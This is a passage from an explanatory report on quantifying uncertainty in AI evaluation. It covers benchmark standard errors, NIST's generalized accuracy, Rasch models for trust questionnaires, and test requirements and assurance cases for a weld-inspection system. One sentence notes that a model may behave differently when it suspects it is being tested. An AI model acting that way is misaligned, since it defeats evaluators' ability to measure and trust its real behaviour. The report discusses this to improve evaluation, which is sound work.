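where $u$ is the standard uncertainty, an uncertainty in the form of a standard deviation. The derivative is the sensitivity, or how much the result changes when an input changes by one unit. The squared uncertainty of the result is thus the sum of each input's squared uncertainty times its squared sensitivity.

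JCGM illustrates the rule with a voltmeter. The scatter in repeated readings gives their average an uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The manufacturer's accuracy specification contributes another 8.7 microvolts, which more readings would not reveal. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{12^2 + 8.7^2}$, or about 15 microvolts. Metrologists call an evaluation from repeated data Type A and an evaluation from other information Type B. AI evaluators often report only the uncertainty from scatter, which in this example would be 12 microvolts instead of 15.

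The weight of advice is how far a person moves towards advice, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. The rule also explains why this weight is unstable when that distance is small. Suppose an engineer's first and final estimates of a repair time each have an uncertainty of one hour. If she moves from 40 hours to 55 after advice of 60, her weight is 0.75 with an uncertainty of about 0.05. If she moves from 58 to 61 after the same advice, her weight is 1.5 with an uncertainty of about 0.56, because she started only two hours from the advice. The 0.56 is rough, since the rule treats $f$ as linear over the range of the uncertainties.

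Inputs that share an error need a different calculation from independent ones. JCGM describes ten resistors connected in series, all calibrated against a single standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. The rule for independent inputs would give the total resistance an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms. But any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so their uncertainties add up to 1 ohm.

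### The uncertainty of a benchmark score

A benchmark score is the average of many results, each of which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If a system answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, each result has a variance of $p(1-p)$ and a sensitivity of $1/n$, so the standard error of the score is

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 80% correct on 200 questions, this is about 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

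The questions may share errors, as the resistors do. Suppose the 200 questions concern 40 texts, with five questions on each, and the system gets either all five questions on a text right or all five wrong. The benchmark then contains only 40 independent results, and the standard error is 6.3 points.

When two laboratories report different results, their uncertainties help to show whether the difference needs explaining. JCGM calls two results compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple, often 2, of the standard uncertainty of the difference. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model got 80% of 200 questions right, and another reports 86% for the same model on 200 different questions of the same kind. The 6-point difference is less than twice its standard uncertainty of about 3.7 points, so the results are compatible and chance could explain the gap. A 12-point gap would mean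 that either a laboratory had underestimated its uncertainty or the quantity had changed between the measurements, for example because the company had updated the model.

The standard error of 2.8 points does not include uncertainty from prompt wording. Suppose an evaluator rewrites the instructions in ten equally sensible ways and the model's scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The uncertainty for a single wording is then $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 4^2}$, or about 4.9 points. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it only to about 4.5, so the evaluator would do better to average over several wordings.

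Errors in the reference diagnoses can shift a classifier's measured accuracy. If a lesion classifier is right in 90% of cases but 5% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, it will agree with the reference in about 86% of cases, assuming two possible diagnoses and unrelated errors. Testing more cases would narrow the confidence interval around that figure but would not correct it.

The standard error of a benchmark score captures the uncertainty from the choice of questions only if the questions are a random sample of the cases that people care about. Even a large benchmark of clear photographs taken by specialists provides little evidence of how a system will perform on blurred ones from patients' phones.

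A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, and asking it more questions would not correct for that.

JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns that leaving out important sources of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification. A hospital that requires 75% accuracy might accept a score of 80% with a standard error of 2.8 points but ask for more tests if the uncertainty were 4.9 points.

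### The uncertainty of one person's trust score

The same rule gives the uncertainty of a questionnaire score. In the four-item scale used earlier to explain Cronbach's alpha, each item has a variance of 1 and every pair of items has a covariance of 0.5. If the covariance reflects people's trust, half of each item's variance is error. The total is the sum of the items, so each item has a sensitivity of 1, and the squared uncertainty of the total is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. One person's score therefore has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

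Psychologists usually get this figure from the standard deviation of the scores, $s$, and their measurement reliability, $R$:

$$u = s\sqrt{1-R} = 3.16\sqrt{1-0.80} \approx 1.4.$$

If each of the four items is scored from 1 to 5, the total ranges from 4 to 20. A person who scores 14 has a 95% interval from about 11 to 17. The difference between two people's scores has a standard error of 2 points, so a gap of 3 points is weak evidence that one trusts the system more than the other.

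Averages are much more precise than individual scores. If 100 randomly chosen users complete the questionnaire, the standard error of their mean is $3.16/\sqrt{100}$, or about 0.3 points. The questionnaire can therefore be precise enough to compare two versions of an interface but too imprecise to decide which doctors need more training.

The standard error of 1.4 points reflects only how inconsistently a person answers these four items. With the test-retest coefficient of 0.74 that Larasati and colleagues found for their medical scale, the standard error would be 1.6 points, because it would also include changes between the two occasions. Neither figure includes an error that affects every item on both occasions. Someone who always chooses high numbers gives very consistent answers, so the formula counts the resulting error as part of her trust.

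Another researcher might have chosen four different items, and the same person would score higher or lower on them. The mean for 100 computer science students also describes doctors only if doctors trust the system to the same degree. If the company updates the system after the survey, the scores describe trust in the earlier version.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

An evaluator has to decide what a benchmark score is meant to estimate before calculating its uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions the benchmark could have contained, including similar ones that nobody has written.

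Both have the same best estimate, the average score, but different uncertainties. Suppose a model always answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is 80%. For benchmark accuracy, only the 40 inconsistent questions create uncertainty, and running the model several times reduces it. For generalized accuracy, there is also the chance that another set of 200 questions would have been easier or harder, which extra runs cannot reduce. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

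| | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Generalized accuracy | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The usual formula, which gave 2.8 points, is therefore right for generalized accuracy after one run but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show that one is better at such questions in general.

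Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which statisticians use widely in other fields. A simple model of this type is

$$\ln\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}} = \beta_m + b_i,$$

where $P_{mi}$ is the probability that language model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\beta_m$ is the model's capability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The analyst treats the values of $b_i$ as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread from the data.

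Generalized accuracy is the average of $P$ over that distribution, which is not the same as $P$ for a question of average difficulty. For example, a model with $\beta = 2$ has an 88% chance of answering a question with $b = 0$ correctly. If half the questions have $b = -2$ and half have $b = 2$, its chances are 98% and 50%, so its accuracy is 74%.

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that all the methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

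The analysis also found that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their performance varied more from question to question. The average scores don't show this difference, which would matter to a user who needs the same answer every time.

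The narrower intervals may understate the uncertainty if question difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, or if some models are good at exactly the questions that others find hard. Mixed models give analysts some ways to check these assumptions. It is also hard to specify which questions generalized accuracy applies to. GPQA-Diamond is not a random sample of all possible science questions, so "similar questions" has no precise boundary. A hospital would still need to test models on a sample of its own cases.

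### What NPL and LNE do

NPL's work concerns the uncertainty of individual AI outputs rather than benchmark scores. Adel and colleagues consider a measurement incomplete without a stated uncertainty, and say the same should apply when a machine-learning model estimates a quantity such as temperature. The traditional method for evaluating uncertainty assumes a known equation connecting the inputs to the result. A machine-learning model replaces that equation with one learned from data, which adds uncertainty about the equation itself.

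Adel and colleagues set out seven requirements for calculating the uncertainty of a model's predictions. The model must be flexible enough to capture the real relationships in the data but must also work on new data, because an uncertainty calculated from a bad model is unreliable. The uncertainty must include random variation and grow where training data are scarce, so a system trained mostly on summer weather should give wider ranges in winter. It must also include errors in the inputs, which many current methods leave out. Finally, the method should follow metrology's exact definition of uncertainty and be practical for very large models. These two aims conflict, since methods that need less computation are usually less rigorous.

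Adel and colleagues concentrate on models that estimate continuous quantities, so the requirements suit a thermocouple better than a chatbot. NPL's melting algorithm takes its inputs from a calibrated instrument, whereas a chatbot's inputs are sentences. Adel and colleagues also propose that explainable AI supports traceability, but this uses the term loosely, because an explanation may show which part of an image influenced a diagnosis without linking the diagnosis to a reference.

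Proponents of stating uncertainty expect it to increase transparency and trust. It clearly increases transparency, but its effect on trust depends on the user. A doctor who learns that a result could be wrong by 20% may reasonably trust the system less. Only an experiment with users could show how trust changes.

LNE, the French national laboratory, tests AI systems and certifies how companies develop them. Its AI evaluation laboratory has several testing platforms for studying the reliability and performance of algorithms and of products that contain them. LNE can also test products under vibration, extreme climates and electromagnetic interference. It also organises challenges in which developers' systems compete on the same task, using protocols meant to make the results repeatable and reproducible.

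LNE's own AI certification covers the processes a company uses to design and develop AI. The laboratory presents it as an addition to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A process certificate is evidence that a company works carefully, but it doesn't show how often a particular product is right. A hospital that buys a certified developer's classifier should therefore still ask for test results with their uncertainties. LNE describes its services as a response to the public's need for trust, but these tests and certificates assess systems and companies and don't measure how much anyone trusts them.

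### People as measuring instruments

Psychologists usually regard the questionnaire as the instrument and the respondent as the object of measurement. The metrologist Leslie Pendrill and others have proposed treating the person as the instrument instead. A person responds to a task or statement with an answer, much as a thermometer responds to a temperature with a reading.

To separate the person's contribution to the answer from the item's, they use a model named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. If $P$ is the probability that a person succeeds at a task or agrees with a statement, then

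$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \delta,$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability or attitude and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the item. This has almost the same form as the mixed model for benchmarks, with people in place of language models.

$\theta$ would be a doctor's trust in a lesion classifier, and $\delta$ would be how hard it is to agree with a statement about the classifier. "I would let it decide alone" is harder to agree with than "I would look at its advice", so it would have a higher $\delta$. A doctor with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of agreeing with a statement at $\delta = 0$, a 50% chance at $\delta = 1$ and a 12% chance at $\delta = 3$.

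Because the model puts people and items on a single scale, researchers can compare people without worrying about which items they answered. For two doctors A and B who respond to the same statement, the difference in log-odds is

$$(\theta_A - \delta) - (\theta_B - \delta) = \theta_A - \theta_B,$$

and the difficulty of the statement cancels out. If the model holds, researchers can connect two questionnaires that have some statements in common. This would give trust scores something close to comparability.

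The model also accounts for unequal steps in raw scores. Suppose a doctor answers ten equally difficult yes-or-no statements. Going from five agreements to six raises her estimated $\theta$ by 0.41, while going from eight to nine raises it by 0.81. The uncertainty also varies with the score, which a single standard error for everyone hides. It is about 0.6 for a doctor who agrees with half the statements and more than 1 for one who agrees with nine out of ten, because her answers to statements she would almost certainly accept provide little information about her.

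*Looking for a broader mindset in psychometrics* is sympathetic to the emphasis on people and complains that researchers tend to forget about respondents once they have validated a questionnaire. Researchers have also used Rasch analysis on a questionnaire much like a trust scale. *A Questionnaire for Assessing User Satisfaction With Mobile Health Apps* describes 14 statements adapted from a survey about an app for eating more vegetables. The researchers removed some statements that concerned only vegetables so they could use the questionnaire for other health apps.

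Critics doubt that the scale has a real unit. Analysts call a difference of 1 in $\theta$ a logit, but its size depends on how consistently people answer. *The Role of Entropy in Construct Specification Equations (CSE)* discusses an extended model with a factor $\rho$ for this consistency, which can be written as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \rho(\theta - \delta).$$

The basic Rasch model sets $\rho$, which represents how consistently a person answers, to 1 for everyone. If radiologists answer twice as consistently as medical students, the same difference in trust will look twice as large among radiologists. The two groups' scores therefore lack a common unit, such as the metre provides for length.

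The psychologist Joel Michell raised a deeper problem, that the distances in a Rasch analysis come from people's inconsistency. If people answered with perfect consistency, each would agree with every statement up to a certain difficulty and reject all the harder ones. Their answers would give the order of people and statements but not the distances between them. With a ruler, less error means more information about length, but in a Rasch analysis, removing all the error also removes the information about distance.

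Supporters can reply that random variation is a legitimate source of information and that temperature scales also began as conventions. People gradually gained confidence in thermometers because those with different liquids gave similar results. Trust scales could be tested the same way. If two non-overlapping sets of statements gave the same relative distances between the same people, there would be a stronger case that the scales measure a real quantity. A good fit to the Rasch model is weaker evidence, because researchers often drop the statements that don't fit.

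In memory tests, the difficulty of remembering a sequence depends partly on its entropy, a measure of its disorder, so researchers can predict how hard a new sequence will be before anyone tries it. They have no comparable theory for predicting how hard it is to agree with a trust questionnaire item such as "I trust GitHub Copilot".

### What length has and trust lacks

Laboratories that measure length share a unit, the metre, and can compare their results by sending one another reference standards, such as metal blocks of accurately known length. Trust has no unit, no object with a known amount of it and no regular comparisons between laboratories. Laboratories can't use a person, such as a doctor, in place of the metal block, because her trust could change between measurements.

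The lack of a unit may be the least important problem in measuring trust. Rockwell hardness has no unit either, and JCGM classifies it as an ordinal quantity, along with a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. Engineers can still use hardness values to choose a steel because they agree on how to measure hardness. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure trust. Razin and Feigh found 62 questionnaires in 173 experiments.

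AI benchmark results are only partly comparable between laboratories. The share of correct answers means the same thing in each, and evaluators can easily exchange questions. But they often differ in how they put the questions to a model and mark its answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

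Researchers could build a modest reference for trust from existing materials. Scharowski and colleagues' videos of a good and a bad chatbot produced average trust scores of 4.57 and 2.00. Several laboratories could show the same videos to random samples of people, ask the same questions and compare their averages. They could then use the two videos as fixed points, much as early thermometer makers used ice and boiling water. A new chatbot with a score of 3.5 would lie 58% of the way from the bad one to the good one.

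That percentage would still assume equal steps between the answers, and the fixed points would drift. People who use better chatbots every year will probably become less impressed by one that answers simple questions correctly. Laboratories would have to repeat the comparison regularly and publish the date with every score.

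## Turning trustworthiness into testable requirements

Quality managers at the carmaker Renault were reluctant to use an AI system that could check welds on vehicle frames at stations where a human operator already checked them, especially for critical welds. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports that the French research programme Confiance.ai helped Renault by evaluating the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring functions. The evaluation concerned the system's trustworthiness rather than the managers' trust in it. To address a worry like theirs, engineers have to turn it into a requirement that a system can pass or fail.

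### From a worry to a requirement

Suppose a quality manager at a similar plant worries that the system will miss defective welds as the lamps above the line age and dim. Her concern is robustness. *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines robustness as how far an AI system can maintain its level of correctness "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance. Under this definition, a system can also be robust while performing poorly, as long as its performance is steady. A system that catches 60% of defects in any light would be more robust than one that catches 99% in good light and 95% in dim light.

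Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, most of whom work at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, give a more practical account in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025). To quantify robustness, engineers must choose a performance indicator, decide how much it may change, and specify the changes in conditions under which that limit must hold.

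Engineers call the conditions in which a system is supposed to work its operational design domain. Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, argue that nobody can assess a system's trustworthiness attributes until this domain is clear. They complain that many developers of AI prototypes never describe it, or equate it with whatever the training data cover. A plant could instead, for example, measure the light at its welding station for a few months, and might find that it stays between 300 and 900 lux, a unit of illumination.

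To choose what to measure, the engineers can use the goal-question-metric method, which Victor Basili and colleagues developed for software projects at NASA in the 1980s. They first write down a goal that names the object, the quality of interest, the purpose and the point of view. Here it might be to evaluate the weld inspection system's robustness to changes in light, from the point of view of the station's quality manager. They then list the questions she would need answered, and find at least one metric for each:

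| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| How many defective welds does the system miss in normal light? | Share of defective welds missed at 600 lux |
| Does it miss more in dim or bright light? | Share of the same welds missed at 300 and 900 lux |
| Does it catch defects only by rejecting many good welds? | Share of sound welds flagged at each light level |
| Will anyone notice if the light leaves the permitted range? | Share of photographs outside the range that trigger a warning |

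Without the questions, the team might have reported overall accuracy, which is easy to calculate but nearly useless here. If one weld in 1,000 is defective, a system that approves every weld is 99.9% accurate while missing every defect. Even with this method, the team can still overlook a question, such as whether oil on the lens matters more than the lamps.

The first two questions lead to a requirement and a test:

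| Step | Weld inspection example |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder need | The system should still catch bad welds as the lamps age |
| Requirement | Between 300 and 900 lux, it misses less than 1% of defective welds |
| Metric | Share of defective welds missed at each light level |
| Test | Photograph 300 defective welds at 300, 600 and 900 lux, then cut them open to confirm the defects |
| Threshold | No misses at any of the three levels |
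| Recorded evidence | Every photograph and verdict, the laboratory's findings, the camera settings and the software version |

The plant would set a separate limit on false alarms, since a system that flags every weld would pass this test. Engineers could save money by darkening photographs on a computer, but the results might differ because photographs taken in dim light also contain more noise and blur.

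### What 300 tests without a failure show

A system that misses three out of 300, or 1%, could have a true miss rate of up to about 2.6%, at 95% confidence. The plant therefore needs a stricter threshold than three misses in 300 to be confident that the true rate is below the required 1%.

If the true miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of no misses in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect result is

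$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is 0.99% for 300 tests. A system that misses 1% of defects would therefore pass less than 5% of the time. This is a statement about how often bad systems pass, and it doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement. That chance also depends on how good such systems usually are.

The strict threshold also rejects good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would fail at a single light level about 45% of the time. A plant that wants to allow one miss and still support the claim that the miss rate is below 1% needs 473 defective welds instead of 300.

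This kind of test is impractical for demonstrating much lower failure rates. Engineers would need about three million tests without a failure to support a rate below one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the real conditions of use, that the system does not change, and that the testers recognise every failure. Any of these assumptions can easily be wrong for AI systems.

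Similar cases, such as several benchmark questions about the same text, are the most common threat to independence. If 30 faults in the welding equipment each produced ten nearly identical defective welds, the plant's 300 defective welds may provide only 30 independent tests, which support a miss rate below about 9.5%. Likewise, photographing 300 welds at three light levels gives three tests of 300 welds rather than one test of 900.

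A random sample from the production line would contain too few defects. If one weld in 1,000 is defective, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no defects, so a system that approves everything would probably pass. The plant would have to make about 300,000 welds to collect 300 defective ones. Engineers can make bad welds on purpose, but those may be easier to recognise than accidental ones.

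Conditions of use also change. A new steel coating may reflect light differently from anything in the test, and an update to the model can introduce errors that the tested version didn't make. The engineers then need a new test, or a good reason to think the change doesn't affect the result. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because nobody can draw a random sample of the questions people will ask next year, and an attacker who finds one prompt that makes the chatbot fail can use it thousands of times.

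Repeated attempts weaken the evidence that a passed test provides. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a miss rate of 1%, and the plant tests each on 300 new defective welds, the chance that at least one version passes without missing a defect is about 63%. A plant that records only the successful attempt will badly overestimate the system's reliability. Engineers should keep the failed tests in the record and report how many versions they tried.

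### Assurance cases

Even a perfect test result isn't enough for the quality manager to decide whether she can do without the human inspector. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation use an assurance case to connect test results to decisions like this. It consists of a claim about the system, an argument for the claim and the evidence supporting the argument.

The main claim might be that the system misses less than 1% of defective welds when the plant uses it in its normal lighting. The argument divides this into three smaller claims:

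- The light at the station stays between 300 and 900 lux. The evidence is the record from a light sensor.
- Within that range, the system misses less than 1% of the kinds of defects in the test. The evidence is the test on 300 welds.
- The defects in the test resemble those the plant will produce. The evidence is a comparison with the plant's repair records.

Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. The third claim is easy to overlook in a test report, but the test result means little without it.

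Engineers can express doubt in words by listing defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a technician may have cleaned the camera before the test, or the repair records may include only defects that inspectors noticed. For each defeater, the team can show that it is wrong, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt in the case for the manager to see. The people who built the system want the case to succeed, so an outside reviewer will often find more defeaters than they do.

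Some engineers also put numbers on their doubt. If the main claim follows from three smaller claims, and $d_i$ is the probability that claim $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{main claim is false}) \le d_1 + d_2 + d_3.$$

If the doubt is 2% about the light, 5% about the test and 3% about the resemblance, the total doubt is at most 10%, even if the doubts are related. But the 5% is a judgement and doesn't follow from the test's 95% confidence level.

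Such doubts can matter more than the test result itself. If there is a 10% chance that the main claim is false, and the system would miss 20% of defects in that case, the overall chance of missing the next defect could be as high as

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029,$$

or nearly 3%. Testing thousands more welds of the same kind would reduce the first term but hardly affect doubts about the lighting or the choice of defects. The team would do better to spend the money on a trial at the station, with the human inspector still checking every weld.

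These numbers can also look more precise than they are, since two experts may reasonably assign 3% and 15% to the same doubt. The numbers are most useful for identifying which doubt affects the decision most.

### Quality models for finding missing requirements

The plant needs many things from the system besides robustness to light. To check for others, engineers can use a quality model, a structured list of characteristics with definitions. The best known is ISO/IEC 25010, a product quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO (2023) revised it to include safety, interaction capability and flexibility among its main characteristics.

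The full list has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has several sub-characteristics. For example, performance efficiency includes "time behaviour", and an engineer who reads this may realise that nobody has specified how quickly the system must judge a weld before the next frame arrives.

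A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts the model to AI. The draft of its second edition adds six sub-characteristics:

| Addition for AI | Main characteristic | Possible requirement for weld inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Reliability | Misses stay below 1% from 300 to 900 lux |
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | The system learns to recognise a new type of defect from 50 examples |
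| User controllability | Interaction capability | An operator can override a verdict before the frame moves on |
| Transparency | Interaction capability | Managers receive the test results and the permitted conditions |
| Intervenability | Security | An operator can stop the system in time to prevent harm |
| Environmental sustainability | Performance efficiency | Each inspection uses no more than a set amount of energy |

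According to the draft, AI systems, particularly those based on machine learning, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A requirement for an AI system therefore usually needs to specify an error rate and a confidence level, whereas a requirement for a calculator could just specify the right answer.

More of a quality isn't always better. CEN warns that functional adaptability has no simple scale from bad to good, because a system that keeps learning may make unhelpful outcomes more likely. If the weld system learns from operators who approve doubtful welds when the line is behind schedule, it will approve more doubtful welds.

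National standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026. ISO still lists it as under development, and it will replace the 2023 edition. A 2024 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against these quality models, and ISO plans a new edition that will include a set of measures. Neither quality model supplies the 300 lux or the 1%, so each plant has to set those values itself.

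### Where the standards put user trust

Product quality concerns the system itself, whereas quality in use concerns how using the system affects people. ISO (2023) gave quality in use its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019, which requires evaluators to specify the context of use. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a reference page for software architects, lists beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability as the three main characteristics of quality in use.

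The standard lists user trust under acceptability and calls it "trustworthiness", meaning how far users or other stakeholders "have confidence that their expectations are met in a verifiable way". The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 called a similar sub-characteristic "trust".

The new name is unfortunate because two ISO/IEC documents use "trustworthiness" for different things. The definition in ISO/IEC 25019 describes people's confidence. Another document, quoted in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", which is a property of the system. An engineer who follows both documents could report a user survey and a robustness test under the same heading.

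The standards offer little help with measuring this confidence. ISO/IEC 25022 (ISO, 2016) provides a basic set of quality-in-use measures, but for the older model. ISO is preparing a replacement, ISO/IEC 25000-22, with measures for the 2023 characteristics. *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use* confirms that acceptability and beneficialness need new measurement methods, but deals mainly with beneficialness.

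Until the replacement appears, a team measuring user trust has to choose a questionnaire and check that it is valid for the people who will answer it. To fit the definition, the questions should also cover whether users can verify that the system meets their expectations. An operator may feel confident in the weld system without ever seeing what happens to the welds it approves.

Unlike ISO's quality models, lists of trustworthiness characteristics focus on what could make an AI system harmful or untrustworthy. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. ISO's product model is much broader and includes ordinary qualities such as how easily engineers can install or replace the software.

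The two also organise the same concerns differently. Fairness is one of NIST's seven characteristics, but it has no separate entry in the draft AI product model. The draft mentions it in a note in the quality-in-use model on "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which also covers privacy, accountability, human control of technology and labour practices. Nobody could test all of these with one metric, so a team with serious concerns about fairness would have to break this category down much further. Fairness may hardly matter for weld inspection, but it could be the most important requirement for software that screens job applicants.

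### The Confiance.ai programme

The French government made Confiance.ai part of its national AI strategy in 2021. According to the AI news site ActuIA, the programme had a budget of €45 million over four years and 13 founding members, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and several research institutes. Its main aim was to help companies use AI in critical products and services. It also funded four projects from the humanities and social sciences, including an experimental study of users' trust in an AI system.

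Mattioli and colleagues describe the programme's plan for assessing trustworthiness. Engineers arrange the relevant attributes in a tree, find a way to evaluate each one, convert the results to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combine them. The last step was still unfinished in 2023.

The programme's 2023 tree grouped attributes under technology, interaction, ethics and trusted intermediaries such as certification bodies. Some attributes fitted several branches (explainability could go under ethics or interaction), and the team admits that it placed them arbitrarily. By 2024, Awadid and colleagues were using six main attributes: data and knowledge quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control.

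They call attributes that contain others "macro-attributes". Atomic attributes are at the ends of the branches, and engineers can assess them directly with a metric or a specified form of proof. In the weld example, robustness would be a macro-attribute, and the miss rate at 300 lux would be a metric for an atomic attribute below it. This structure lets a reader trace a general statement about robustness back to particular tests.

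Awadid and colleagues also propose metrics for training data. Completeness is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma(d_i),$$

where $\gamma(d_i)$ is 0 if data item $i$ is missing and 1 otherwise. If 200 of 10,000 weld records lack a photograph, completeness is 0.98. The formula can't detect a type of defect that nobody recorded in the first place, so a complete dataset can still be a poor guide to the plant's welds. For that, the programme has separate measures of diversity and representativeness, such as statistical tests of whether the data match the distribution expected in use.

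For correctness, they suggest

$$\frac{1}{1+d(\omega,\omega_m)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between a recorded value $\omega$ and the real value $\omega_m$. If a record gives a weld's width as 5.0 mm and the real width is 5.5 mm, the correctness is 0.67. In micrometres, the same error gives 0.002. Awadid and colleagues leave the choice of distance to experts in each field, who should divide the error by something meaningful, such as the largest error the plant can accept. Otherwise, the score depends on the unit.

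Requirements also need to use standard terms correctly. Mattioli and colleagues state that a classifier with a precision close to 1 has not missed any true positives, but that describes recall, the share of real defects that the system finds. A system that flags only one of 300 defective welds, and nothing else, has perfect precision because its only flag is correct. A plant that confused the two measures could therefore approve a dangerous system.

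In a second industrial case from the programme, the gas company Air Liquide used AI to count bottles for its inventory, but rain, snow and darkness interfered with the counts. Its engineers used generative AI to remove water droplets and snowflakes from the images and make night images look like day, rather than retraining the model. IRT SystemX reports fewer errors at night and "precision rates higher than 98%", but gives no earlier rate for comparison and no figure for missed bottles. An image generator might also remove a bottle or invent one, so the robustness requirement should cover every step from capturing the image to counting the bottles.

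IRT SystemX describes the Renault weld project as the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's method. It gives no error rates and doesn't report whether the quality managers became willing to use the system. The case is evidence that engineers could apply the methods in a factory, but it doesn't show that the results changed anyone's trust.

In March 2024, the partners opened their methods and a catalogue of software components, many of them open source, to companies and researchers. The components cover nine areas, including robustness, explainability, uncertainty and data management. The programme was due to end late that year, and IRT SystemX announced plans for a foundation to maintain the methods and attract international members. The partners also hoped the methods would become a de facto global standard.

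### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

A plant with thorough test records still has to explain them to people who won't read hundreds of pages. Steinmetz and colleagues designed the Trust Calibration Maturity Model to summarise how well developers have examined an AI system for a particular user and task. An expert rates the system from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions. Level 1 means nobody has usefully addressed the dimension. Level 2 requires basic steps, level 3 a systematic analysis, and level 4 a comprehensive analysis that also considers how people work with the system.

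A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. The lighting test alone would not bring the weld system to level 2 for bias and robustness, because the engineers would also have to identify major sources of bias and measure at least one. They might find, for example, that the system misses more defects on one car model than another.

As examples, Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT with the language model GPT-4 as a tool for answering an analyst's questions about nuclear science. They also scored a set of PhaseNet models, which detect the arrival of seismic waves, as a tool for analysing earthquakes in Italy.

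| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

GPT-4 had done well on general science questions, but its score for performance was only 2 because the available results did not concern nuclear science. PhaseNet scored 3 because researchers had tested it on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. Its recall was 0.80 ± 0.05, so it missed about one seismic phase in five. PhaseNet's higher score means that its performance is better known, not that it is more accurate.

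This is a sensible way to help people adjust their trust, since an analyst who knows that a system misses a fifth of events can plan for it. But not all five dimensions work this way. A high usability score requires a good interface, and a high safety and security score requires real protections. A reader who sees a 3 therefore needs to know which dimension it measures to tell whether the system is good or only well understood.

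The rule that a system must meet every criterion can also hide progress. Researchers had identified sources of bias in PhaseNet and measured bias in its data, but PhaseNet stayed at level 1 because nobody had measured robustness. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest noting such partial achievements beside the score.

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. A natural next step would be to have several experts score the same system independently and compare the levels they assign. The researchers say the model has been very useful in conversations about trustworthiness, but they report no experiment on whether users who see the scores trust systems more appropriately.

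### NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework

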